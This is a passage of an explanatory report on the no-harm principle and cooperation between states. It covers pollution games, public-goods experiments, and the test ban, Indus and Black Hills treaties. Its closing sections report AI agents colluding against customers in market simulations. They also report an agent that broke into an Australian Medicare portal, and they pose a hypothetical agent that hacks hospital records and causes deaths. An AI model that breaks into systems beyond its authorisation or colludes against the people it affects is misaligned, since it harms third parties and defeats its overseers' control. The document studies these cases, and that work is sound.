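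Suppose an upstream country saves 2 a year by letting a factory dump waste in the river, and the waste costs the downstream country 6 a year. Stopping would leave the two countries 4 better off in total, but the upstream country would lose 2. The downstream country could pay it to stop. If the downstream country would notice dumping at once, any yearly payment above 2 would be enough. If it would take L years to notice, the upstream country could dump the waste and still collect the payments until then, so the yearly payment would have to be at least 2/δ^L, where δ is the upstream country's yearly discount factor. With a δ of 0.9, the minimum payment rises from 2.2 for a delay of one year to about 3 for a delay of four.

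Paying the polluter reverses the no-harm principle, which puts the burden on the source state. It also gives governments a reason to threaten pollution to get paid. When several countries would benefit from a payment, each would like the others to make it, which FAO points out is also a free-rider problem.

An affected state can instead use leverage on another issue. The textbook chapter *Strategic Interactions and the Environment* describes the Cod Wars, in which Iceland extended its fishing zone in 1972 to exclude British trawlers and Britain sent naval vessels to protect them. Britain gave way in 1976 after Iceland threatened to close an important NATO base. Iceland was much weaker at sea, but it controlled something that Britain and its allies needed. A small downstream state with nothing comparable would have to pay or put up with the waste.

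### A treaty among ten states

With many states, even mutual harm becomes hard to control. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) set out a widely used model of the problem. FAO gives an example with ten identical states, rescaled here to smaller units to make it easier to follow. Each unit of pollution that any state cuts is worth 1 to every state. Cutting q units costs a state q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. If the ten states together cut Q units, a state that cuts q units has a payoff of Q − q²/2.

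A state acting alone cuts only one unit, because a second would cost it more than the 1 it gains. If all ten do this, the total cut is 10, the cost to each is 0.5, and each has a net gain of 9.5. If all ten choose what is best for the group, each cuts 10 units, because they count the benefit to everyone. The total cut is then 100, the cost to each is 50, and each has a net gain of 50.

Suppose instead that only some states sign a treaty. The members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, so if there are three members, each cuts three units, while each outsider still cuts one.

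| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | What a member gains by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 27.5 | 51.5 | 12 |
| 10 | 50 | No outsiders | 31.5 |

A treaty with three members is stable because no member gains by leaving and a fourth state would do better staying out. The treaty raises the ten states' combined payoff from 95 to 143. Full co-operation would raise it to 500, so the treaty achieves about 12 percent of the possible gain.

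The treaty fails to grow because the penalty for leaving is too weak. If one of ten members leaves, the other nine respond by cutting nine units each instead of ten. The total cut falls from 100 to 82, so the leaver loses 18 in benefits, but it saves 49.5 by cutting one unit instead of ten. Its net benefit rises from 50 to 81.5. To hold all ten states together, a lone outsider would have to face a further penalty of at least 31.5, nearly two-thirds of what it would get from full co-operation.

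The figure of three depends on the shape of the costs and benefits. FAO lists versions of the model in which the stable number of members ranges from none to all. But in the version where everyone may join, when there are many states, most of them join only if full co-operation would add little to what they would do anyway. A long list of members can therefore mean that a treaty requires very little, as the 1979 acid rain convention did.

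Barrett also modelled a game that repeats indefinitely, in which states will not carry out a punishment that they would all prefer to renegotiate. He reached the same pessimistic conclusion about problems that many countries share.

The first model assumes that members always demand the cut that is best for them as a group, but they might keep more members by asking for less. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested several sets of rules in a laboratory and mostly confirmed the theory's pessimistic predictions. But groups often came close to the best possible result when every player had to take part in negotiations over the lowest common denominator, the smallest contribution that anyone proposed. States can stay away from such talks, so this result is more encouraging about modest treaties than about getting every state to join them.

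### Mäler's acid rain game

Barrett's ten states are identical, but some European countries sent most of their sulphur abroad and others received most of theirs from abroad. The Swedish economist Karl-Göran Mäler included these differences in his "acid rain game" of 1989. In his model, a country acting alone cuts sulphur until removing the last tonne costs as much as the damage that tonne would do at home. Countries acting together also count the damage to their neighbours.

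A hypothetical example shows why this can leave one country worse off. Each tonne of sulphur does €1,000 of damage where it lands. Thirty percent of country A's sulphur lands at home and 40 percent lands in country B. Sixty percent of B's sulphur lands at home and 5 percent lands in A. In both countries, the cost of removing another tonne rises by €10 for every thousand tonnes already removed.

| | Country A | Country B |
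|---|---|---|
| Sulphur removed when acting alone | 30,000 tonnes | 60,000 tonnes |
| Sulphur removed when acting together | 70,000 tonnes | 65,000 tonnes |
| Extra cost | €20 million | €3.1 million |
| Extra benefit | €12.3 million | €19 million |
| Net result | Loses €7.8 million | Gains €15.9 million |

Together the two countries gain about €8 million, but A will refuse unless B pays it at least €7.8 million. Mäler found the same pattern in Europe. According to the textbook chapter *Strategic Interactions and the Environment*, he concluded that the cheapest way to cut emissions there would leave some countries worse off, and that the countries that gained would have to compensate them.

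Britain was the largest loser in Mäler's results. *Optimal Acid Rain Abatement Policy for Europe* (Halkos and Hutton, 1994) reports that only about a third of the sulphur dioxide Britain emitted in 1990 came down in Britain. Mäler's method may have exaggerated the loss, because he inferred how much each government cared about damage from the emissions it already allowed. A government that did not yet know its lakes were dying would therefore appear not to care about them.

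The game fits Britain's refusal to join the 1985 sulphur protocol. But Britain accepted an 80 percent cut in 1994 without being paid to. By then the switch to gas was making the cut much cheaper, which probably gave Britain the incentive that a payment provides in the model.

*The Acid Rain Differential Game* (Mäler and de Zeeuw, 1998) later added the soil's limited capacity to neutralise acid. Once that capacity is gone, cutting emissions does not quickly restore it. Delay therefore does lasting damage, which a single-year model leaves out.

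### Students who can punish one another

If governments were purely self-interested, few would spend money to punish a free rider when they could leave that to others. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, a working paper for an article published in 2000, Fehr and Gächter (1999) tested whether people behave this way. They divided 112 students into groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to all four members, so contributing it cost the giver a net 0.6 tokens and earned the group a total of 1.6. If everyone contributed everything, each would finish the round with 32 tokens, but a free rider among three full contributors would finish with 44.

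The students played ten rounds in which they could only contribute, and ten in which they could also see what each member had given and pay to reduce that member's earnings. Taking away 10 percent cost one token, and taking away 30 percent cost four.

| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
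| New group each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

When punishment was possible, 82.5 percent of the students in fixed groups gave all their tokens in the last round, even though a selfish player has no reason to pay for punishment when no rounds are left, and a selfish free rider should know that. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger at free riders. In fixed groups, students who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two-thirds of their earnings for the round to punishment.

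Punishment was unusually easy in this experiment. It cost little, and punished players learned only the total taken from them, so they could not retaliate against a particular player. A state that suspends a treaty or imposes a tariff does so openly, so the target can retaliate in kind. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, a modelling study, notes that punishment is widely considered very difficult to implement in international agreements.

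People also seem reluctant to set up penalties even when they are allowed to. In *Learning from regulatory failure*, a 2024 experiment on a shared resource, 96 percent of the groups agreed to conserve it, but only about a third created any system for enforcing the agreement. Groups with enforcement earned a median of about 398 tokens, compared with 358 for groups without it. But the groups chose whether to have enforcement, so the more co-operative ones may have been more likely to agree on penalties.

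### Disasters with an uncertain threshold

Some spillovers could cause a disaster for everyone if they pass a certain level. The disaster would itself be the penalty, so states might hold back without an enforcer. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

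The obvious solution was for each student to buy 15 chips, at a cost of €6. Anyone who bought none would save €6 but bring the total down to 135 and lose €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, though neither was binding.

When the students knew the threshold, 18 of the 20 groups avoided the loss. It made no difference whether they knew the exact size of the loss or only that it lay between €10 and €20. Another 20 groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, and none of them avoided the loss. These groups proposed higher targets than the others, about 167 chips on average, but bought fewer than 80. Most students gave less than they had pledged.

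Each student's incentives explain the difference. When the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction was worth €0.15 to the student who bought the chip. Adding the €0.05 that every chip paid brought the student's return to €0.20, but an expensive chip cost €1. The chip was worth €2 to the group as a whole, so buying it made sense for the group but not for the student.

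A narrower range makes each chip more valuable. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) calculated that the incentive to stop at a safe level would disappear if the range exceeded about 16 chips. They compared five ranges, with ten groups each.

| Possible threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
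|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 range still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. Co-operation therefore collapsed near the theoretical dividing line. The results at the two extremes match those from 2012 and probably come from the same groups, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence.

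Scientists might reduce such uncertainty in time by spotting early signs of a disaster. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, noted that the earlier students had played only one round and had faced the same uncertainty throughout. They gave 240 participants, in groups of six, ten rounds to contribute. Some groups knew at first only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240, and learned halfway through that it lay between $108 and $132. This warning increased co-operation and made disaster less likely, but not reliably. A vaguer warning, which placed the threshold between $84 and $156, did not have this effect.

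In these games everyone suffers the same loss, which gives each player a reason to co-operate. A source state whose waste poisons only its neighbour lacks that reason, even if scientists know exactly where the neighbour's threshold lies.

### Trade penalties

Trade is a promising source of the penalty that Barrett's treaty lacks. Trading partners can punish each other directly, whereas a country that stops cutting pollution to punish another hurts everyone, including those that kept their promises. In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would tax carbon and put tariffs on imports from outsiders. He assumed that countries would agree beforehand not to retaliate against the club. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) argued in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that this promise is not credible, because a country that faces a tariff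 does better by imposing one in return.

One experiment examined what happens when outsiders do retaliate. Each player in a group of five gained 3 by refusing to contribute to a common good. Free trade with each of the other four players was worth another 3 in one version and 1 in the other. Once the group linked the two issues, players traded freely only with those who had made the same choice. If the other four all contributed, a player who refused gained 3 but lost trade worth 12 or 4, so contributing was better. A player who contributed alone gave up the 3 and also lost all free trade.

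Linking trade to the common good therefore creates two stable outcomes, one where everyone contributes and one where no one does. When trade was worth 3, a player did better by contributing if at least three of the other four did. When trade was worth 1, a player did better by contributing only if all four others did, so a single doubter could make the arrangement fail.

The experiment involved 600 German students. In the "unilateral" groups, one vote was enough to link the issues, and everyone could still choose whether to contribute. In the "multilateral" groups, the link took effect only if three players voted for it, or four where trade was worth less, and those who voted for it had to contribute. The multilateral rule resembles a treaty that enters into force only after a set number of states have ratified it.

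When trade was valuable, both systems worked well by the end. When it was less valuable, every unilateral group tried linking at the first opportunity, and their average earnings fell slightly below what they had earned without linking. In the last phase, the unilateral groups that linked contributed 72 percent of the maximum, while the multilateral groups that linked contributed the full amount. Multilateral groups took longer to start linking, but a delay did less damage than a failed attempt. After a failed attempt, unilateral groups kept failing or gave up on linking in 15 of 18 cases.

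The multilateral groups' success depended on an enforcer, however, because the rules of the game forced players who voted for the link to contribute. Where a majority could introduce the link but could not bind itself, groups did no better than under the unilateral system. Barrett and Dannenberg defend this binding rule because international law obliges states to comply with treaties that are in force. But states can break that law, so the experiment shows that a reliable commitment is valuable, but not how states could create one. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argued that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, and warned that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

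### AI agents in shared-resource games

AI researchers now run similar games with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Many use GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the version in which AI agents act as fishermen. The agents choose their catches, talk, and choose again for up to 12 simulated months. The game ends early if the fish run out.

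In the original version, the lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the agents leave doubles by the next month. Five agents can therefore take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If each takes 15 tonnes, the remaining 25 grow to only 50, and another attempt to take 15 tonnes each would empty the lake.

According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models in the original study preserved the resource, mainly because the others failed to work out the long-term effects of what they took. These failures are weak evidence about free riding, since an agent that misjudges how fast fish breed may ruin the lake without meaning to cheat anyone. The results may also be out of date, because models have improved greatly since 2024, and the 2026 fishery study still used older ones such as GPT-4.1.

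In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents proposed and voted on their own rules for the fishery. When fish were plentiful, this led to a 22.5 percentage point increase in the share of games in which all five survived, but the advantage disappeared when the lake could not feed them all. Here too the software put the adopted rules into effect, so the study tested whether agents can write useful rules more than whether they would follow them voluntarily.

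AI agents co-operate better in some other settings, though not always to everyone's benefit. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which agents acting as competing firms colluded or divided up a market at their customers' expense, without being instructed to. The same paper reports that results in shared-resource games also depend on how power is distributed and on whether the agents develop norms. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) examines how such norms develop.

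AI agents are also an unreliable substitute for human subjects. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* cites a comparison of models with 20 datasets on human behaviour, in which even the strongest models matched people only modestly. The games are better evidence of how AI agents treat one another under rules that a program enforces.

### From the laboratory to governments

Students in these experiments decide alone, play for perhaps €20 or €30 and leave after two hours, whereas a government answers to voters and companies, may lose office before an agreement's benefits arrive, and will deal with the same neighbours for decades. A student may punish a free rider out of anger at a small cost, but a finance ministry would probably consider what a tariff would achieve before supporting it. Most of these games also give every player the same resources, which leaves out the differences in power that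 matter so much between states.

Laboratory failures are more informative than successes. The groups failed every time when students knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, even though the students could communicate, understood the rules and had only nine partners each. Nearly 200 governments with conflicting interests are unlikely to find the same problem easier, although they have longer to learn and more ways to reward one another. The models' exact numbers, such as a limit of three members, depend on the payoffs the modellers chose and are not forecasts.

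The treaty record matches the models in several places. Finus and Tjøtta found that the 1994 sulphur targets were close to what each country would have chosen out of self-interest, much as Barrett's model implies for a treaty with many members. The ozone treaty required far more and every state still joined, but it had the trade ban and payments that the treaty in the model lacks. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment produced a tipping effect, and they cite a 2015 study by Ulrich Wagner that found the same effect in the ozone treaty, where early ratifications led other countries to ratify because of the trade restrictions.

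The Trail Smelter case fits the simple model of one-way harm less well. Under that model, the United States would have paid Canada to stop the smoke, but Canada paid the United States. Each government could imagine being the victim next time. A general rule against cross-border harm can turn a series of one-way disputes into something closer to mutual restraint, because a state that is the source of harm in one dispute expects to be the victim in another. A state that is nearly always the source, or too powerful to fear its neighbours, has much less reason to accept the rule.

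## Limits kept and broken between rivals and unequal powers

A state may limit the harm it does abroad because it accepts the law or because restraint serves its interests. Friendly neighbours usually have both reasons, so we cannot tell from their record which one matters. The two reasons are easier to tell apart when the parties are enemies, or when one grows so strong that it no longer needs the other's consent.

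Three treaties illustrate limits between rivals or unequal powers. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 limited nuclear fallout between enemies that could destroy each other, and it had no court to enforce it. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 has detailed procedures for settling disputes, but India and Pakistan have fought several wars since signing it, and India is upstream. In the 1868 Fort Laramie Treaty, the United States promised to keep its citizens out of Sioux land, and within a decade it had become much more powerful than the Sioux. Of the three, this case is the closest to that of an AI system that no longer needs human consent.

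Four conditions might sustain such an agreement: each side can hurt the other, each can detect cheating, both accept some forum for disputes, and each still needs something from the other. Three hand-picked cases can show how these conditions work and fail, but not how often. All three cases are also famous, so the selection may miss limits that rivals quietly kept for decades, which would be much harder to find.

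### Fallout and the test ban of 1963

A large nuclear explosion in the open air throws radioactive dust into the stratosphere. The dust falls over the following months and years, mostly in the same hemisphere. It contains strontium-90, which resembles calcium and so passes from grass to milk to children's bones. Soviet tests therefore contaminated Soviet children as well as American ones, along with people in countries that had no nuclear weapons.

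The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 under an informal moratorium. At the end of 1959 the United States announced that it was free to resume, but did not. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. Tests in 1961 and 1962 released more than half of the explosive energy of all atmospheric nuclear tests.

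Talks on a permanent ban on all nuclear tests stalled over inspection. Seismologists could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year. The Soviet government, which feared spying, offered two or three.

Tests in the open air did not raise this problem. In September 1949, an American weather plane over the Pacific collected dust from the first Soviet bomb days after the explosion. In July 1963, the negotiators left out underground tests and agreed to ban the rest in less than two weeks. The treaty has no inspectors and no procedure for settling disputes. A party can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

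The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It also bans any underground explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state under whose "jurisdiction or control" it takes place. On paper, this rule on debris is stricter than the no-harm principle, which applies to the same activities, because it has no threshold of significant harm and a state cannot excuse itself by showing that it took due care.

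None of the three powers has tested a weapon above ground since. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the world's average annual dose from fallout peaked in 1963, at about 5 percent of natural background radiation, and later fell to about a twentieth of that peak.

The arms race continued underground, where the United States carried out roughly 700 more tests and the Soviet Union nearly 500. Some tests by both countries leaked debris across borders. In January 1965, a Soviet explosion meant to create a reservoir in Kazakhstan sent detectable debris as far as Japan. When the United States asked for an explanation, the Soviet government replied that the amount was too small to count as a violation. Neither side left the treaty over these leaks, so in practice both tolerated some debris that the treaty forbids.

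France and China refused to join the treaty. Both were still developing their weapons and saw it as a way for the leading powers to keep them behind. France tested above ground until 1974, which led to Australia's case against it, and China did so until 1980. The two countries' tests account for about 30 of the roughly 440 megatons exploded in the atmosphere. The treaty worked without them only because the countries that caused most of the fallout signed it.

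Three of the four supports were present and held. Each superpower was exposed to the other's fallout, could detect it from outside the other's territory, and wanted the other to stop. They had no forum, the fourth support, but managed without one. This is good evidence that enemies can keep a self-enforcing agreement on a spillover.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty is stronger evidence that the superpowers would accept a limit requiring small sacrifices than that they would accept one requiring large sacrifices. Both had just finished long series of tests, could continue testing underground, and hoped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The failure of the earlier moratorium, which involved the same parties and the same danger, is only limited evidence that a binding treaty made the difference. The moratorium also covered underground tests, so breaking it offered more to gain and carried less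 risk of detection.

### The Indus rivers

The border that divided British India in 1947 left Pakistan's farms dependent on rivers that flow through India first. In April 1948 the Indian province of East Punjab shut off several canals to Pakistan for some weeks. The two governments signed the Indus Waters Treaty in 1960, after years of talks brokered by the World Bank. More than 300 million people now depend on the basin, according to Chatham House's *India and Pakistan still cannot agree to restore the Indus Waters Treaty* (2026).

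The Indus Waters Treaty assigns whole rivers to each country instead of sharing each one. India received the three eastern rivers, which carry about 33 million acre-feet of water a year, and Pakistan the three western ones, which carry about 135 million, according to Global Rift's *India Froze the Indus Treaty. Now the Water Itself Is the Weapon* (2026). (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) India may still use the western rivers for limited purposes, including hydroelectric plants that store little water. A commission with one member from each country exchanges data and inspects projects. Disputes it cannot settle go to a neutral engineer or a court of arbitration.

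The treaty survived wars in 1965, 1971 and 1999. This is weak evidence that the law restrained India, which had little opportunity to break the treaty in a way that mattered because it had no dams large enough to hold back the western rivers. Dividing the rivers also meant that the two governments rarely had to agree on anything. Western governments and the World Bank helped pay for new dams and canals in Pakistan, which made the division acceptable there. India is downstream of China on other rivers, so it had some reason not to set a bad example.

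The treaty's process for settling disputes broke down well before the treaty itself did. In August 2016 Pakistan asked for a court of arbitration to rule on the design of Indian hydroelectric plants, and in October India asked for a neutral expert to consider essentially the same questions. The World Bank paused both requests, then let them proceed in 2022, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders a Supplemental Award on Competence* (2025) recounts. India has never accepted the court, which it considers improperly constituted. According to Hussain's *Pakistan Wins Indus Waters Battle at The Hague* (2026), the commission last met in May 2022, and Pakistan says India has blocked inspections since 2023.

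On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of backing the attack, which Pakistan denied. A day later India put the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" and said the treaty would stay that way until Pakistan had convincingly and permanently stopped backing cross-border terrorism. In May the two countries exchanged air and missile strikes for several days before agreeing to a ceasefire.

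India was in effect making its own no-harm claim, that Pakistan let people use its territory to attack India. It used water to press that claim because it is upstream and Pakistan cannot do the same to India.

The court of arbitration, a panel of five lawyers and engineers, continued the case without India. In June 2025 it held unanimously that a government cannot end a case already under way by suspending the treaty. In August its award interpreting the treaty set a general rule that India must "let flow" the western rivers, according to Dawn's *Govt hails Hague court's award saying India must 'let flow' waters*. Under a further award in May 2026, India could store less water behind its new dams than its engineers had planned, ThePrint (2026) reported.

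In April 2026 the court held a three-day hearing on whether India's suspension of the treaty was lawful, and India did not respond to the court's invitation, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026). On 31 August the judges ruled unanimously that the treaty "remains fully in force", according to a press release quoted by Arab News.

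According to ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026), the court looked through India's public statements for possible grounds and rejected each one. Sovereignty does not entitle a state to drop a treaty it has signed. Pakistan had no duty to renegotiate, and the court found evidence that it had been willing to discuss changes. Support for terrorism, even if India could prove it, would not breach a treaty that deals only with water. Population growth, energy needs and climate change did not meet the strict test for a fundamental change of circumstances.

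The court also held that the suspension was not a lawful countermeasure, partly because it disabled the procedures for settling disputes and would prevent India from resuming its obligations. A lawful countermeasure has to be reversible as far as possible.

The court also ordered India not to pour concrete above certain levels at the Ratle hydroelectric plant, because it expected India to finish much of the plant before the neutral expert could rule on its design. The limits last until 90 days after the expert's decision. Ahmed and Saaliq (2026) report in *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan* that the decision is due in July 2027.

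India rejected the Court of Arbitration's award on the Indus Waters Treaty and repeated that the treaty remains in abeyance, according to News On AIR's *New Delhi rejects Court of Arbitration award on Indus Water Treaty* (2026). In November 2026, Pakistan raised the matter at the United Nations, and India's ambassador accused it of misusing the discussion for propaganda (Hindustan Times, *'Misuse discussion for propaganda'*, 2026).

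So far, the practical effect has been on the timing of river flows more than their volume. *Water flow in River Chenab stabilising* (Bhutta, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Pakistan asked India to explain an unusual drop in the Chenab, one of the western rivers. An opinion piece in Dawn blamed India for emptying and refilling the Baglihar reservoir without notice, and described disrupted irrigation at a critical stage of the wheat season. Pakistan can measure such a drop when it reaches the border, but by then farmers have no time to prepare.

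India's stated ambitions go much further. In June 2026 its water minister said the government was working to stop "every single drop" from reaching Pakistan, according to AFP (2026). One tunnel project would carry about 1.9 million acre-feet a year from the Chenab to an eastern river, which is about 1.4 percent of the western rivers' flow by Global Rift's figures. The loss would matter more to farmers who depend on the Chenab in the dry season.

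Hassan Abbas, a Pakistani water expert, told Hussain that the western rivers "are protected by geography, not primarily by the treaty". Indian dams on the Chenab hold only about a million acre-feet and must release water once they are full. Uttam Kumar Sinha, an Indian specialist, agrees that India cannot stop the rivers' flow, and says in Krishnan's *India rejects Hague ruling on Indus waters* (2026) that large storage and diversion projects would take years or decades.

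Pakistan has one other protection. Its officials have repeatedly said they would treat any attempt to deny the country its water as an act of war, and Pakistan has nuclear weapons. That threat might deter India from blocking a river, but it is hardly believable as a response to one badly timed reservoir release.

In this case the forum failed first. India then needed the treaty less, as suspending it became a way to press Pakistan on terrorism. The rulings have strengthened Pakistan's legal position, and Ahmer Bilal Soofi, a former Pakistani law minister, told Hussain that they give Pakistan a clear basis for its own countermeasures. But they have not brought India back to the commission. The river itself still limits what India can do, though each new reservoir or tunnel would weaken that limit.

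### The Black Hills

The United States signed the Fort Laramie Treaty after losing a small war. From 1866 the Sioux and their allies fought to close the Bozeman Trail, a road to the Montana goldfields that ran through their hunting grounds. In December 1866 they killed an entire force of 81 men near one of the army's forts. The government also wanted its troops to protect the transcontinental railway, then being built farther south. It agreed to abandon the forts, and the Sioux leader Red Cloud signed only after the soldiers had left.

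The treaty reserved what is now South Dakota west of the Missouri River, including the Black Hills, for the "absolute and undisturbed use" of the Sioux. The United States promised to keep unauthorised people out, arrest any of its citizens who wronged the Sioux, and compensate the victims. These promises resemble a source state's duty to control private persons, but add a duty to pay. No later sale of the land would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult Sioux men signed it.

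The balance of power changed quickly. The railway opened in 1869 and gave travellers another way west, so the government no longer needed peace on the Bozeman Trail. White hunters were destroying the buffalo herds, and many Sioux came to depend on government rations. In 1874 an army expedition under George Custer reported gold in the Black Hills.

For a time the army turned prospectors away, as the treaty required. The government tried to buy or lease the hills in 1875, but Sioux leaders refused its terms. That November President Grant decided to have the army stop resisting the miners but leave the official ban in place. War followed in 1876. The Sioux and Cheyenne defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June, but they could not feed themselves through a long campaign.

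In August 1876 Congress barred further funding for the Sioux's food until they gave up the Black Hills. Commissioners took an agreement to the reservation, but only about 10 percent of the adult men signed it. Congress enacted it anyway in February 1877.

The Sioux then had no court to go to, because they needed the government's consent to sue it, just as a state needs another state's consent before an international court can hear its claim. Congress gave that consent in 1920. The Sioux filed in 1923 and lost in 1942, and they could argue their main claim again only after Congress passed another special law in 1978.

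In *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that Congress had taken the Black Hills without just compensation. It upheld an award of $17.1 million, the land's estimated value in 1877, plus 5 percent simple interest a year. Over 103 years the interest came to about $88 million, for a total of roughly $105 million. One mine in the hills, the Homestake, produced about 40 million ounces of gold before it closed in 2002.

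The Court did not return land, and the Sioux have declined the money. Their leaders say the Black Hills were never for sale and fear that accepting payment would end the Sioux claim to the land. The award has stayed in government accounts, and press reports in recent years have put its value at well over $1 billion.

Anyone could see the miners' camps, but easy detection did not protect the Sioux. The United States first stopped needing Sioux consent, and soon afterwards the Sioux lost their military power. They had no forum for their claim until more than 40 years after their land was taken, and that forum could award only money.

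### When one side outgrows the other

The supports differed between the three cases as follows.

| | Test ban | Indus rivers | Black Hills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could each side hurt the other? | Yes | By force, but only India can withhold water | Yes in 1868, hardly by 1877 |
| Could the injured side detect a breach? | Yes, for tests above ground | Yes, but often too late to prepare | Yes |
| Was there a forum? | No | Yes, but India rejects the court | Not one the Sioux could use until 1920 |
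| Did each side still need the other? | Yes | Less on India's side | Not on the American side after about 1875 |
| What failed first? | Nothing | The forum | The American need for consent |

Of the three agreements, the only one without a forum lasted best. This does not show that forums are useless, because rivals may create them mainly where they expect trouble. But on the Indus, a forum did not make up for a lack of mutual need, and the Sioux won in court but did not recover their land.

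In a 1995 article on the causes of war, the political scientist James Fearon explained why changes in power are so hard to handle by agreement. A rising party can promise today not to use its later strength, but once it is strong it has no reason to keep that promise. The other party may foresee this and prefer to fight while it still can. In the earlier game between two polluting countries, restraint was worth 3 a year to each side and mutual harm was worth 1. If one side becomes strong enough that open conflict is also worth 3 to it, no amount of patience will make it keep the agreement, however quickly the other side detects cheating.

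Law still had some effect in the two cases that went badly. In 1980 a broken treaty helped the Sioux win a judgment against the United States that they could not have won by force. This required a constitution that bound the United States and judges whom its government would obey. But the same legal system had also let Congress break the treaty. In 1903 the Supreme Court held that Congress could override treaties with Native American nations on its own authority, so the United States largely controlled the rules that the two parties shared.

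An unequal agreement can last if the weaker party keeps something the stronger one wants. The United States is far more powerful than Mexico, but the two have kept a treaty on their shared rivers since 1944. The United States sends Mexico 1.5 million acre-feet a year from the Colorado River, and Mexico owes an average of 350,000 a year from tributaries of the Rio Grande. When Mexico fell far behind in 2025, the United States refused a request for a special delivery to Tijuana and threatened tariffs, and Mexico agreed to send more. The treaty survived the dispute. Texas farmers depend on the water Mexico sends, which gives the United States a reason to preserve the treaty. The Sioux could no longer offer the United States such a reason once the railway was open and prospectors had found gold.

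## Applying the no-harm principle to AI harms between states

Most companies with the most capable AI systems are in the United States or China, so other countries will probably suffer AI spillovers far more often than they cause them, like a country downstream on a shared river. Because no international court has applied the no-harm principle to AI, showing how the principle's elements would work requires a hypothetical case.

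A company in state A runs AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. It tells one to collect prices from hospitals in state B. The agent is blocked by a login page, so it finds a flaw in the software that 40 hospitals use for patient records. It breaks in and corrupts the records while copying them. For three days doctors cannot look up records or order drugs, ambulances have to go elsewhere, and some patients die. Nobody at the company intended this, and state A's government did not know the agent existed.

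### The Medicare break-in

A much milder version happened in Australia in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents a minister tabled in parliament. The American company OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, where it read program files and created a small test file on the server.

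OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the event, it emailed an address for public tips at Services Australia, which runs the portal. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the breaches also affected a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and Victoria's health department.

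Germany was involved as well as Australia. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency around unintended AI behavior* (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a communally edited German website earlier that year and used it as a message board.

### Who is responsible for an agent

Jurisdiction is fairly simple in the hospital case. The company is on state A's territory, so state A can regulate it and owes the duty. If the agent ran on rented servers in state C, state C might owe a duty too. Under the ICJ's climate opinion, an injured state can invoke the responsibility of each state in breach separately.

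The no-harm principle is harder to apply when an AI system has a long supply chain. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is the obvious defendant, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. If a hospital in another state downloaded the model and ran it itself, the government of the developer's country could argue that the harmful activity took place entirely in the hospital's state.

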